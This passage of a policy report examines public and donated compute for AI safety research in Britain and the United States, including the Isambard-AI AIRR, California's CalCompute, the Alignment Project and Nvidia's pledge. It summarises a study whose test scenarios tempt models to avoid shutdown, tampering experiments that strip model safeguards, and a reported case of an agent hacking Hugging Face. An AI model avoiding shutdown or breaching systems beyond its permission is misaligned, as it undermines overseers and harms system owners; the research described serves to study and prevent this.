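| Gateway | Researchers in universities, companies and other organisations | Up to 10,000 |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | Up to 20,000 |
| Innovator (closed January 2026) | Larger research teams and partnerships | 50,000 to 150,000 |
| AI open access (closed July 2026) | Researchers and AI developers in any sector | 50,000 to 1.4 million |
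| Sovereign AI | Start-ups that the government's fund supports | Up to 1 million |

Gateway is the easiest to enter. One member of the joint delivery team checks that a project is in scope, would benefit from the machine and raises no compliance concerns. UKRI (2025) aims to give successful applicants access within two months, and they then have three months to use their hours. NAIRR's start-up requests serve much the same purpose and get an answer in two weeks.

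The open access call of summer 2026 offered up to 8 million GPU-hours in total, about a sixth of Isambard-AI's theoretical annual output and enough for 160 projects of the smallest size or five of the largest. Each applicant reviewed up to five other applicants' proposals. These came from a separate pool so that a harsh score could not improve the reviewer's own ranking. Applicants who did not return their reviews on time were disqualified. Proposals were placed in three tiers based on their reviews. Those in the top tier had priority for the hours, and a partly random draw could decide among the other strong proposals. UKRI and BIST made the final decision.

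The scope of that call is a problem for safety researchers. *AI open access call* (2026) lists the priorities as AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technology. Fit with one of them was an assessment criterion. The first included new algorithms and software tools, so an interpretability team could probably have made a case, but it would have had to persuade reviewers who were themselves competing for compute time to do science with AI.

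The government has also run calls on subjects it chose. One, *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers*, invited university and public-sector groups to propose short projects on fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials discovery, or defence and national security. An independent panel of AI researchers judged the proposals. Another, *AIRR compute opportunity AI for science*, was the first in a planned series of "mission-driven" calls and offered awards of 200,000 and 1 million GPU-hours. UKRI and BIST can pause an open access project to make room for urgent national needs, which is a risk for a team partway through a long training run.

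Gateway is enough for many safety studies. The transcoder study described earlier used at most 1,000 GPU-hours, and even the larger model that Minder and colleagues pretrained took only 6,300. Pretraining four versions of a model that size would take about 25,000 hours, which is more than Gateway allows but less than the 50,000-hour minimum for the open access call. That call is now closed, and the government's page lists only Gateway and Rapid Access as open to applicants. Academic safety researchers who need more than 10,000 hours have to wait for another call or try a separate scheme such as the Alignment Project.

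### Companies and the Sovereign AI fund

Sovereign AI is a £500 million government venture fund for British AI companies. It can give each start-up up to 1 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, worth about $3 million at the rental price of August 2026. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* names the first recipients. The fund bought a stake in Callosum, which builds infrastructure for AI systems, and awarded computing time to six others:

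- Prima Mente, which uses AI to study biology
- Doubleword, which makes AI models cheaper to run
- Cosine, which sells a coding assistant
- Cursive, which generates online content in real time
- Odyssey, which trains models to predict how the world behaves
- Twig, which designs microbes in automated laboratories

Judging by those descriptions, none of these is primarily a safety company. If all six received the maximum, they could use 6 million hours in total, three quarters of what the whole open access call offered researchers.

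When companies apply through UKRI's own routes, subsidy rules allow free compute to cover only part of a project's cost, and the company has to fund the rest. Universities do not face this limit. For a small company, the limit is 70% in early research and 45% in experimental development, the stage closest to a product. For a large company using Gateway, the limits are 50% and 25%. A small company that received compute valued at £45,000 for experimental development would therefore need to put in at least £55,000 of its own. The rule keeps companies from treating the AIRR as a free cloud service, but it also applies to their safety work, so a start-up building evaluation tools gets no better terms than one building a chatbot.

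### What users have to agree to

Anyone requesting time on Isambard-AI must accept the University of Bristol's *Access Terms*, a contract between the university and the user's institution. The most detailed rules in the contract concern national security. Users must obey British and American export controls and follow the Trusted Research principles, government guidance on protecting research from theft and misuse by foreign states. The university relies on users' answers to a due diligence assessment and can restrict the places they exchange data with. It may suspend users who appear to break the terms, stop their programs to protect the system, and close their accounts after a serious breach.

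The rules on AI are much less specific. Users must comply with the European Union's AI Act and any British AI laws where these apply, and must run AI in line with government guidance. This adds little for an academic project, since the EU Act exempts models made solely for scientific research and Britain has no general AI statute. The terms forbid illegal and "immoral" uses, listing examples that range from money-laundering to insulting behaviour. They do not require developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities, or to decide before training whether it would be safe to publish. Users must secure their accounts and data, but the terms set no particular standard for protecting a model's parameters from theft.

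An ethics clause in the underlying grant covers building and running the machine, but not the research that users carry out on it. The University of Bristol's *Schedule 1* makes the university and its funder jointly responsible for identifying ethical issues "relating to the Project" and obtaining any approval needed before work begins. The definition of "the Project" expressly excludes users' research.

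Any ethical review of that research happens elsewhere. Applicants to the open access call had to explain how they would handle ethical questions and responsible innovation, and reviewers scored their answers as one of four criteria. NAIRR's published criteria contain no equivalent. The check is still weak, because the reviewers were fellow applicants with no stated expertise in AI risks, and the call set no minimum practices for projects. In April 2026, Baroness Lloyd, a government minister, told Parliament that "binding contractual and operational conditions" ensure responsible and lawful use of the AIRR (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The conditions are binding, but in the published contract they deal mainly with security, legality and openness.

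Users must also publish useful results and make them freely available. This creates the same difficulty for safety research as NAIRR's open-results rule. The word "useful" may leave some room to withhold dangerous details, but the contract provides no procedure for deciding when to do so.

The terms also ban all commercial use, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the programme. Rapid Access is meant to help companies develop AI products before they go on sale, and Sovereign AI gives start-ups computing time to help them grow. UKRI may regard work before a product's launch as research, and the start-ups may have separate contracts. The grant dates from October 2023, before the government began promoting the machine as a way to support business, and its published terms still reflect the earlier purpose.

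### What became of the safety purpose

That earlier purpose gave safety a prominent place. The grant began in October 2023, the month before Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit. It was meant to support research "that informs frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety", as well as academic and public research in general. Its access principles list AI safety research first and name the government's Frontier AI Taskforce as a user. The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute around the time of the summit and is now the AI Security Institute. According to a summary of the Taskforce's work by the industry association techUK (2024), it had helped DSIT and the university to establish the machine and expected to use it.

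The published principles do not reserve any share of the hours for safety or for the institute. Under them, none of the institute's use may "flow through to commercial outcomes". Read strictly, that could stop it from testing companies' models and telling them about faults, although a sensible reading would probably allow this.

There seems to be no public total of the institute's hours on Isambard-AI, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has been a major user. It may not need the machine to test proprietary models, which is some of its best-known work, because those models usually run on their developers' own hardware.

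In roughly the first five months of 2025, almost 60 projects used about 100,000 GPU-hours on the 168 chips of Isambard-AI's first phase, an average of about 1,700 per project. Running continuously, the chips could have delivered about 600,000 hours in that time. The university mentions AI safety among the projects' subjects but gives no breakdown. The low usage may partly reflect the difficulty of setting up a new system, but it suggests that a shortage of chips was not holding back safety research on Isambard-AI at that stage.

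Later examples are just as brief. The university describes one project on training AI agents to be secure and how easily an attacker can corrupt them, and another that looks for skin-tone bias in skin cancer detection apps. It does not give either project's results or compute hours.

### Safety studies that used Isambard

Published papers are a better record. *Deep Ignorance* and the study by Tice and colleagues credit Isambard. Tice and colleagues took the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* as their baseline, which saved them one of four long training runs.

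Their experiment compared four versions of the model. The baseline was trained on ordinary text. For the filtered version, the team removed most discussion of AI using a blocklist that flagged about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two versions were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which showed AI systems choosing harmful actions in one version and choosing well in the other.

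The team then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. The misaligned action was always tempting, for example because it would help the AI avoid being shut down. For the 2,671 scenarios based on articles and other popular sources, the team had generated training documents about similar situations, on average about 2,800 of each kind per scenario. It had generated none for the other 1,503, which were based on textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

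| Training data | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The right-hand column matters more because it covers scenarios that the documents didn't match. A model could do well on the matching scenarios by learning from thousands of documents about almost the same choice, but the improvement was nearly as large on the others. By contrast, the documents about misaligned AI made no difference outside the scenarios they matched. The evidence that bad examples worsen behaviour is therefore much weaker than the evidence that good examples improve it.

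After all four models had gone through the same post-training, however, the one trained on added documents about misaligned AI chose misaligned actions less often than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for later training to correct. The difference could also be due to chance, since there were no repeat runs. The scenarios test which of two written answers a model prefers, and an agent with real tools might behave differently.

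The three new models needed about 20,000 GPU-hours each, or roughly 60,000 in total. Renting that much time would have cost about $180,000 at the August 2026 price, a large sum for a small research group. Isambard-AI could provide it in 11 hours using all its chips.

*Deep Ignorance* used Isambard for its tampering experiments, which train a finished model further to undo its safeguards, in this case the removal of dangerous knowledge. Open-weight models need this test because their developers cannot stop anyone who downloads them from trying the same. The test also suits an academic allocation, since the compute-heavy pretraining is already complete.

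These papers show that outside groups can do serious safety research with public compute, including pretraining experiments that most academic clusters could not support. The AIRR would need to publish hours by subject to show how much of the machine's time goes to such work.

### The 2026 evaluation

In November 2026, BIST published an evaluation of the AIRR by the consultancy London Economics. Salmon (2026) reports in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* that universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. Around two fifths of surveyed users said access had led to new products, services or other innovations, and the vast majority thought the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access. The evaluators called the speed of construction "remarkable".

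The survey is encouraging, but people who received free computing time have an incentive to praise it. Salmon mentions no comparison with unsuccessful applicants, which would help show which projects would have gone ahead anyway on other machines. A companion report puts the return on Britain's public spending on AI compute at £6 for every £1. That estimate covers economic benefits across all the country's AI compute investments, so it is weak evidence about whether the AIRR has made AI systems safer.

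London Economics found that capacity was sufficient during the period it studied, but warned that demand already appeared to be reaching the system's limits as new allocations began, particularly those for Sovereign AI. If the shortage grows, safety researchers will compete with start-ups that have dedicated access and with scientists whose subjects are official priorities. The original grant emphasised safety, but it does not guarantee safety researchers any hours.

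BIST also published a study of future demand by another consultancy, Technopolis. Salmon reports that the study estimates current British demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, rising to 1.1 trillion by 2031. The current figure cannot be right as reported, because it would keep about 4 million H100s running day and night. The study also estimates that national programmes meet about 15% of demand, which would be at least 5 billion hours, or more than 100 times the output of Isambard-AI. Writing billions instead of millions would explain the discrepancy, but that is a guess, and the figures are too unreliable to use for planning.

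The study's findings on where people get their compute are more plausible. Almost half of the users surveyed had access through local or private clusters, and companies relied heavily on commercial clouds. National facilities accounted for just under a third of academic use. Technopolis cautions that its survey probably over-represents people who already use those facilities, so the true share may be lower.

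## CalCompute: California's planned public cluster

CalCompute is a proposed public computing cluster for AI in California. One section of SB 53, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, sets up a consortium to design the cluster, but not to build it, and to report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. The section takes effect only when the state funds this work. By late November 2026, there was no sign that the state had done so.

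### From SB 1047 to SB 53

CalCompute first appeared in SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have set some of the first American safety rules for AI developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and then set up a working group of experts. Wiener's later bill, SB 53, follows the group's recommendations, according to *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025), a press release from the Economic Security Project, an advocacy organisation whose affiliate co-sponsored the bill.

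Most of SB 53 concerns companies. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. They can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

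None of the 16 findings that open the law mentions public computing, so they don't explain why legislators put CalCompute in the same bill. The Economic Security Project presents the bill's duties and the cluster as answers to the power of a few large companies. The duties make those companies more accountable, and the cluster gives everyone else another source of computing power. Legislators probably had a political reason too. Opponents can easily portray a bill that only adds duties as hostile to innovation, whereas a public cluster offers something to universities and start-ups.

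The duties would almost never apply to the cluster's users. At the rate used earlier for pretraining estimates, 10^26 operations take about 70 million H100-hours, or all of Isambard-AI for about 18 months. A researcher who fine-tunes someone else's larger model also seems to be exempt, because the definition of a frontier developer counts the computing power the developer itself used. Any safety rules for CalCompute's users would therefore have to come from the cluster's own terms.

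### What the consortium has to design

The consortium has 14 unpaid members. The Secretary of Government Operations, whose agency hosts the consortium, appoints eight: four from universities and national laboratories, and four experts in technology and AI. The Speaker of the Assembly appoints three representatives of labour organisations, and the Senate Rules Committee appoints three members from groups with relevant expertise, such as ethicists and consumer advocates. The law reserves no seats for safety researchers, though they could fill several of them.

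The consortium's report must cover seven subjects:

- the public, private and non-profit cloud computing that California already has
- the cost of building and maintaining CalCompute, and possible sources of funding
- its governance and operation
- the rules for using it, including how to choose users and projects
- the state's technology workforce and fair ways to strengthen it
- any proposed partnerships or contracts with companies and other non-government bodies
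- how to give priority to existing public employees in creating and running it

The law sets no budget, number of chips or minimum speed, so the cost analysis would have to start with how large a machine California wants. Isambard-AI's £225 million gives some idea of what a large one costs. The law requires CalCompute to include "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform" and the staff to run it and help people use it. It does not name the owner, but the requirement appears to rule out relying only on donated cloud credits, which companies can pause, as several did with NAIRR.

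The consortium must make reasonable efforts to place CalCompute within the University of California (UC) "to the extent possible". If CalCompute is placed there, the university may accept private donations for it. The governance recommendations would need to specify whether donors have any say in who uses the cluster, as NAIRR's donors do through its matching committee.

### Whether the stated purpose binds users

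The law's language on safety is broad. The consortium must design a cluster that advances the development and deployment of AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". At a minimum, the cluster must foster research and innovation that benefits the public and expand access to computing resources. A cluster used mostly by medical researchers and start-ups could meet both requirements without supporting any safety research.

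The phrase is an instruction to the consortium about CalCompute's design and does not bind users. The law does not define "safe" or require anyone with an allocation to test a model, secure its parameters or withhold dangerous results. Such conditions would belong in the rules for use. The consortium could also recommend reserving a share of computing hours for safety research, or make safety a criterion for choosing projects.

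Even these would only be recommendations, which the legislature could ignore. The consortium dissolves when it submits its report, so its members would have no official role in defending them. The federal and British programmes suggest that a general statement of purpose would not be enough. Safety had priority in NAIRR's first call but a smaller place in later ones, and the grant for Isambard-AI named safety research as a purpose without guaranteeing it any hours. A share of compute reserved for safety research would be harder to drop if it were written into the law that funds CalCompute.

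### The missing appropriation

The last clause of SB 53's CalCompute section says the section becomes operative "only upon an appropriation in a budget act, or other measure", and the bill itself provided no money. Until there is an appropriation, there is no working consortium and the January 2027 deadline has no legal force.

The 2026-27 budget was the first full opportunity to fund CalCompute. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026), for a hearing that April, includes a request from the governor for money to carry out SB 53. He wanted one permanent position at the Department of Technology and $360,000 for temporary staff and consultants to review the law's definitions of frontier models and developers and report on AI risks. Those duties are in a different section of the law from CalCompute. None of the Government Operations Agency's own requests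 on the agenda was for CalCompute.

CalCompute doesn't appear in the final spending plan either. *General Fund Discretionary Spending in the 2026‑27 Spending Plan* (2026), from the Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's budget adviser, lists new spending from the state's main account. The Government Operations Agency received $4 million for a programme to improve college teaching and $3.6 million for an office of civil rights. UC's items include $22.8 million for local news fellowships and $5.3 million for stadium lighting at Berkeley. The list is strong evidence, but not proof, that CalCompute got nothing, because it excludes special funds and may omit other small items, as it does the Department of Technology's small SB 53 request.

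As of May 2026, nobody had been appointed to the consortium, and appointments had to wait for an appropriation, according to *What the Consortium Does*, a page on the UC CalCompute Coalition's website. The coalition is a group of UC students, alumni and staff that campaigns for the cluster with partners including the Economic Security Project. It states in *What Is CalCompute?* that it is independent of the state, although its website can look official. In May, the group was inviting people to apply for its nominations and doing its own research on the seven subjects, all of it unfinished. Neither the nominations nor the research has official standing. No consortium members, meetings or draft report appear to have become public since then.

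The next chance for funding is the 2027-28 budget. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so a new governor will propose that budget and can also choose the secretary who appoints eight of the consortium's 14 members. If the legislature provides money, it will presumably also have to set a new deadline for the consortium's report. The consortium would then need time to write it, and the legislature would have to decide separately whether to pay for the cluster itself.

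### The case for paying and the objections

Natalie Foster, president of the Economic Security Project, called for CalCompute's revival in a January 2025 commentary for the news site CalMatters, *If California actually wants to lead on AI*. She argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate the infrastructure that AI developers need, which keeps out smaller companies. She said a public cluster would have no profit motive and could serve researchers, government agencies and entrepreneurs who can't afford commercial prices. Foster compared it to the postal service and public investment in broadband, and said it would complement private providers.

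The UC CalCompute Coalition adds, correctly, that training one leading model can cost $80 million to $100 million, which excludes universities, non-profits and start-ups. CalCompute would do little to change that. At $3 an hour, that money buys about 27 million to 33 million H100-hours, more than half of what Isambard-AI could deliver in a year. A cluster of that size could train perhaps one such model a year if it did little else. The case for CalCompute is much stronger for researchers who need a few thousand hours and have no budget for cloud computing. Most of the academics surveyed by Khandelwal and colleagues had no such budget.

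A public cluster would also still need chips, and Nvidia is the main supplier. California would depend less on the cloud companies, but hardly less on Nvidia.

Foster noted that much of the coverage of SB 1047 dealt with its safety rules, and CalCompute itself seems to have attracted little criticism. The most obvious objection is the cost. In February 2026, the Legislative Analyst's Office recommended smaller funding increases for the state's universities because it projected deficits of several billion dollars, according to CalMatters' *Newsom’s final budget sends more than a billion dollars* (2026). The legislature still gave UC and California State University more than $500 million each in ongoing support. Starting the consortium would have cost very little by comparison, since its members are unpaid, but legislators may have been reluctant to begin planning a cluster that would need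 far more money later.

A sceptic could also say that CalCompute would duplicate existing services. The Legislative Analyst's Office made this argument against the $4 million teaching programme, saying universities already offered similar help and federal, charitable or corporate money could pay for such work. Californian researchers can already apply to NAIRR, whose operations centre is in San Diego, and many have campus machines. CalCompute's supporters would need to show that it would offer something these do not, such as large allocations lasting several years. The survey of existing computing that the law requires would be a sensible place to start.

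### What the universities are doing without it

California's community colleges want $21 million next year for a more independent AI network, according to CalMatters' *Why California's Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026). The University of California is considering something similar but has made no formal proposal, and California State University describes its talks with the other two systems as "initial conversations". All three still use commercial products. California State's contracts with OpenAI run through 2029 and cost roughly $56 million.

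UC San Diego developed the most advanced university platform, TritonGPT, with its supercomputing centre. The campus has shared parts of the technology with Berkeley and Merced for their own chatbots. Systems like these generally run open-weight models, which saves money and keeps data on campus.

The colleges' systems meet a different need from CalCompute. A campus chatbot answers many short questions from students and staff, whereas a safety researcher may need direct control of dozens of chips for weeks to train a model or record its internal computations. The same hardware can support both uses if the operators allow it, but the colleges' stated aims are lower costs, privacy and less dependence on one supplier.

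These projects could also compete with CalCompute for state money. The community colleges have an advantage, because the state constitution guarantees about 40% of the general fund to them and the public schools combined. UC, the preferred home for CalCompute under the law, has no such guarantee.

### Empire AI and Utah's state system

Other states have put money into public compute. New York's Empire AI is a $400 million initiative run through a consortium of universities. Foster cites it and the British AIRR as signs of growing support for public computing, but does not mention a safety purpose.

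Utah's project is much smaller. In 2026, its legislature approved $15 million in one-time funding for a supercomputer that the University of Utah manages, according to the university's *State-backed AI supercomputer set to expand research capacity across Utah this summer*. The partners are the computer maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Nvidia and the Huntsman Family Foundation. The university expected the machine to increase the university's computing capacity by 3.5 times, but did not give the machine's speed or number of chips. At Isambard-AI's cost per chip, $15 million would buy fewer than 300 chips, while $400 million would buy roughly 7,500. These estimates are rough because Isambard-AI's cost includes a site and five years of operation, and Utah's partners may have contributed hardware or money.

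Utah also moved faster than California. The university announced the partnership in autumn 2025 and planned to admit its first academic users by mid-summer 2026, followed by companies. It could do this partly because its computing centre already served more than 7,000 researchers and had the staff to run another machine. With an existing host and a direct grant, Utah did not need a separate design body. California's slower approach would let the public see the proposed access rules before the state buys any hardware. A funded cluster would also help California compete for one of NSF's regional hub awards, which do not pay for chips.

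The Utah system is open to researchers, teachers, government bodies and businesses across the state. Its planned uses include cancer and Alzheimer's research, environmental modelling, support for doctors' decisions and analysis of historical texts. The announcement neither lists nor excludes AI safety research. The University of Utah students who used DeltaAI to test the reliability of compressed models could probably do similar work on a machine at their own university.

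## Compute reserved for safety research: the Alignment Project and Nvidia's UK donation

On the shared machines described so far, safety researchers compete for time with biologists, climate scientists and start-ups. Two British schemes avoid this competition by granting compute that recipients may use only for safety research. The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, awards money and cloud credits for research on alignment, or how to make AI systems behave as people intend. In October 2026, Nvidia pledged compute valued at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The Alignment Project is closed to new applicants, and Nvidia has not yet announced how to apply.

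### The Alignment Project

The institute launched the fund in July 2025 with just over £15 million. New partners had raised the total to £27 million by February 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the total. The other partners include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS), public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, and several philanthropic and investment funds. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's contribution of up to $1 million is only for Canadian research, according to CIFAR (2025), the Canadian research organisation that handles it.

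The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13, with grants averaging £450,000. The recipients work in eight countries, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

The UK AI Security Institute published the rules for the first round in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. Reviewers judged whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and likely to have practical results, and whether the team could deliver it. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to improve their plans with a member of the institute's network, who took no part in the final assessment. The institute normally pays grants monthly in arrears, after the team reports on agreed milestones, so it can stop paying for a project that moves away from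 safety. Companies can apply too. According to the institute's *Grants* page, its separate Challenge Fund is for research that would not happen without the fund's money, but the Alignment Project's published criteria include no such test.

It is less clear how much compute the projects received. At launch, the fund offered up to £5 million in AWS credits, and staff decide each project's share case by case. The institute has not said whether the £27 million includes these credits. Split equally among 60 projects, £5 million would give each about £83,000, or $112,000. That would buy about 37,000 H100-hours at the August 2026 rental price of $3 an hour, or about 9,000 at $12.29, the highest rate that IntuitionLabs lists for the largest clouds. The larger amount would almost cover two of the models that Tice and colleagues pretrained, and the smaller would cover less than half of one.

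An equal split is unlikely, because some projects need hardly any compute. For example, Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are using the economics of incentives and information to study how to control AI systems. Other projects involve training and running models. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, both in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The fund also offers credits for querying models through their providers' interfaces, according to the institute's page *The Alignment Project*.

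The grants are less than a year old, and the fund's page does not yet list any findings. In February, the institute planned to open a second round that summer. By August, it had closed applications and thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

### What $50 million a year buys

Nvidia announced its donation on 14 October 2026. Researchers will use chips in British data centres that belong to companies in Nvidia's cloud partner programme, and Nvidia will pay for the computing time. Most of the compute is for the wider British safety and security research community. An unspecified share will go to Imperial College London and two new university laboratories, the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) and the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR).

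Nvidia stated the dollar value of its donation but not the number of chips or hours, or the hourly price. The amount of compute therefore depends heavily on the hourly price used to value it. The table applies the H100 prices given earlier to $50 million.

| Price per H100-hour | GPU-hours a year | Chips running continuously |
|---|---|---|
| $1.38 (small marketplaces) | 36 million | 4,100 |
| $3 (August 2026 rental price) | 16.7 million | 1,900 |
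| $4.50 (Nebius, on demand, October 2026) | 11.1 million | 1,270 |
| $12.29 (highest rate at the largest clouds) | 4.1 million | 460 |

At $3, the donation would supply about a third of the compute Isambard-AI could deliver in a year, and twice what the British open access call of summer 2026 offered to all fields combined. It could pay for about 280 experiments a year the size of Tice and colleagues' experiment.

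British safety researchers may struggle at first to use all the compute Nvidia has pledged. The donation would supply as many GPU-hours in just over two days as all the projects on Isambard-AI's first phase used in five months. Studies of agents can use far more compute than most of those projects did, especially if researchers run hundreds of agents at once. But these studies also need people to design them, and Nvidia's pledge covers only compute. $50 million is about £37 million at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project, so one year of the donation is worth more than the project's entire first round, which also has to pay for salaries.

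Because the pledge is in dollars, the number of hours it buys will also depend on rental prices. At the January 2026 price, $50 million would have bought more than 25 million hours. Prices could fall again over five years, and newer chips do more work per hour, but recipients cannot plan on either.

### Why the gift may cost Nvidia less

If Nvidia values the time at the $4.50 on-demand rate but pays its partners $3 as a large customer, the $50 million of compute would cost it about $33 million. A partner with idle chips might accept even less. Nvidia has not agreed commercial terms with any provider, so the real discount is unknown.

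Nvidia would also recover some of the money through profit on extra sales if the donated work led the cloud companies to buy more of its chips. They are already large customers. In September 2025, Nvidia (2025) announced that it and partners including Nscale and CoreWeave would invest up to £11 billion in British data centres with as many as 120,000 of its chips. *Nvidia se ha propuesto diversificar su apuesta por la IA*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, argues that the donation is not strictly charity, because each project will create demand for Nvidia's hardware.

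The compute is just as useful however the donation is valued. A researcher who would otherwise have to rent 10,000 hours saves the market price, whatever Nvidia pays. The valuation matters more when ministers or journalists compare the donation with public spending, because the government actually spent the £225 million for Isambard-AI.

### What counts as safety research

Nvidia describes the eligible work as "agentic safety and security research". It mentions secure agents, the security of open models and protection against real-world threats, but it has not published a test for deciding which projects qualify. The lack of a test matters most for BOLD and SOFAIR, whose main purpose is to develop new AI methods.

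UKRI set up both laboratories in June 2026 with up to £60 million over six years. The University of Oxford leads BOLD, with University College London (UCL) and Imperial. UKRI describes BOLD's three research areas as new learning algorithms, human-centred AI, and robots and other physical systems. UCL leads SOFAIR, which is designing new model architectures that can run on widely available hardware. UKRI expects both laboratories to produce commercial spin-outs. Its announcement does not mention safety. The case for including BOLD rests on aims stated in the University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI research lab*, such as building systems that "can operate safely and effectively in the real world".

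SOFAIR's work is even harder to classify. Its researchers want to address weaknesses in reasoning, explainability and models' awareness of their own uncertainty, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers join landmark UK Initiative to build next-generation open-source AI*. They are also developing a large open-source model as a testbed. A model that recognises when it may be wrong is safer to rely on, and one that explains itself is easier to check, but better reasoning makes a model more useful for almost any task, including harmful ones. If SOFAIR trained the testbed with Nvidia's compute and later ran safety tests on it, nearly all the GPU-hours would have gone into building a more capable model.

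*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) studied this problem empirically by comparing language models' scores on safety benchmarks, or standard tests, with a measure of the same models' general capability. On many of the benchmarks, more capable models scored better, so a laboratory could report progress on safety just by making its model more capable. The paper proposed defining safety research as work towards goals that can be empirically separated from general capability.

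A funder could turn that into a rule for allocating compute. Applicants would name the measure they hope to improve, and the funder would check how well general capability predicts it across existing models. If capability predicts it closely, applicants would have to show an improvement between models of equal capability. Tice and colleagues would pass easily, since their method improved behaviour while slightly reducing general capability.

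The rule would work badly for other projects. Bergemann and Morris's economic theory has no benchmark score to compare, and software that confines an agent does not change the model. A safety problem that disappears as models improve can also cause harm in the meantime, so a close correlation does not by itself make research on it worthless.

Even the Alignment Project funds work that might fail such a test. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying a training method whose results should be easier to predict, and so perhaps easier to steer towards safe behaviour. They will also test whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance, which an AI company would want even if it cared nothing about safety. The grant is still defensible because predictable training would be valuable for alignment, but experts who can question the team should judge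 that, because a keyword or a list of approved topics would not settle it.

The company Thinking Machines uses another test for what counts as safety research in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026). It invites proposals to improve models' defensive skills, such as detecting attacks, while improving offensive skills as little as possible. Research could make a model more capable and still qualify, provided defenders gained more than attackers. This is sensible for cybersecurity, although attackers and defenders often use the same skills. Each grant provides up to $50,000 in credits for the company's Tinker service, enough for about a thousand of the more expensive fine-tuning runs priced earlier.

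Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, sees much less conflict. "Accelerating AI and accelerating AI safety is the same idea," he told CNBC, according to Asianet Newsable's *Jensen Huang Calls OpenAI ‘One Of The Most Consequential Companies In History’*. He argued that more capable AI had also become more predictable and better grounded. He has a point, because a model that misunderstands its instructions can do damage by accident. But greater capability also lets agents do things that weaker ones could not. One of OpenAI's agents hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*. If Nvidia applied Huang's view when choosing projects, almost all AI research would qualify under the earmark.

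Even a strict definition of safety research would not fully control what a large laboratory does. BOLD already has 3 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, according to ELLIS's recruitment notice *BOLD Fellow in London / Oxford* (2026), which also offers fellows full academic freedom. If BOLD used Nvidia's compute for safety experiments it would otherwise have run on Isambard-AI, it could use the freed hours to develop new learning algorithms. The earmark is more likely to add safety research at an independent group with no other compute, because that group has no hours to free up.

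### Who chooses, and what the donor wants

Nvidia has not named anyone to choose the projects. It also does not appear to have published terms on who may apply, whether it will see results before publication, or what happens if it ends the programme early. These details will largely determine how independent the research is.

The Alignment Project also takes money from companies with a stake in its results, but the institute is the intermediary between them and the researchers. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes OpenAI's assurance that its money does not influence the selection process. OpenAI also joined the coalition after the application deadline. However, the separation is incomplete because the guidance lets each funder score applications by its own criteria. A smaller concern is a conflict of interest among the fund's expert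 advisers. Bengio is on the advisory board, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*, and LawZero received a grant. Other reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, but the institute's announcement does not explain how it handled the conflict.

A donor can influence research by choosing its subject, even if it rejects no proposals. Huang believes that better containment and monitoring would have prevented the security incidents involving AI agents so far, and that AI is "completely in our control", according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang says AI cyber incidents should not be tolerated*. Nvidia's programme reflects this view. It emphasises secure sandboxes, which are closed environments where an agent can act without reaching outside systems, and includes research that uses Nvidia's own OpenShell software and Sentry design.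 Containment is valuable whether or not Huang's wider view is right. But it would be harder to trust if models concealed their aims, and a team studying whether they do might find it difficult to fit the programme.

Research on open models creates a more direct conflict. Nvidia owns Hugging Face, which distributes such models, and Huang promotes them as a way for Europe to compete with the United States. If tampering experiments like those in *Deep Ignorance* showed that developers cannot make open models safe, the results would support restrictions that could hurt Nvidia's business. There is no evidence that the company would suppress such a finding, but the researchers should have a written right to publish it.

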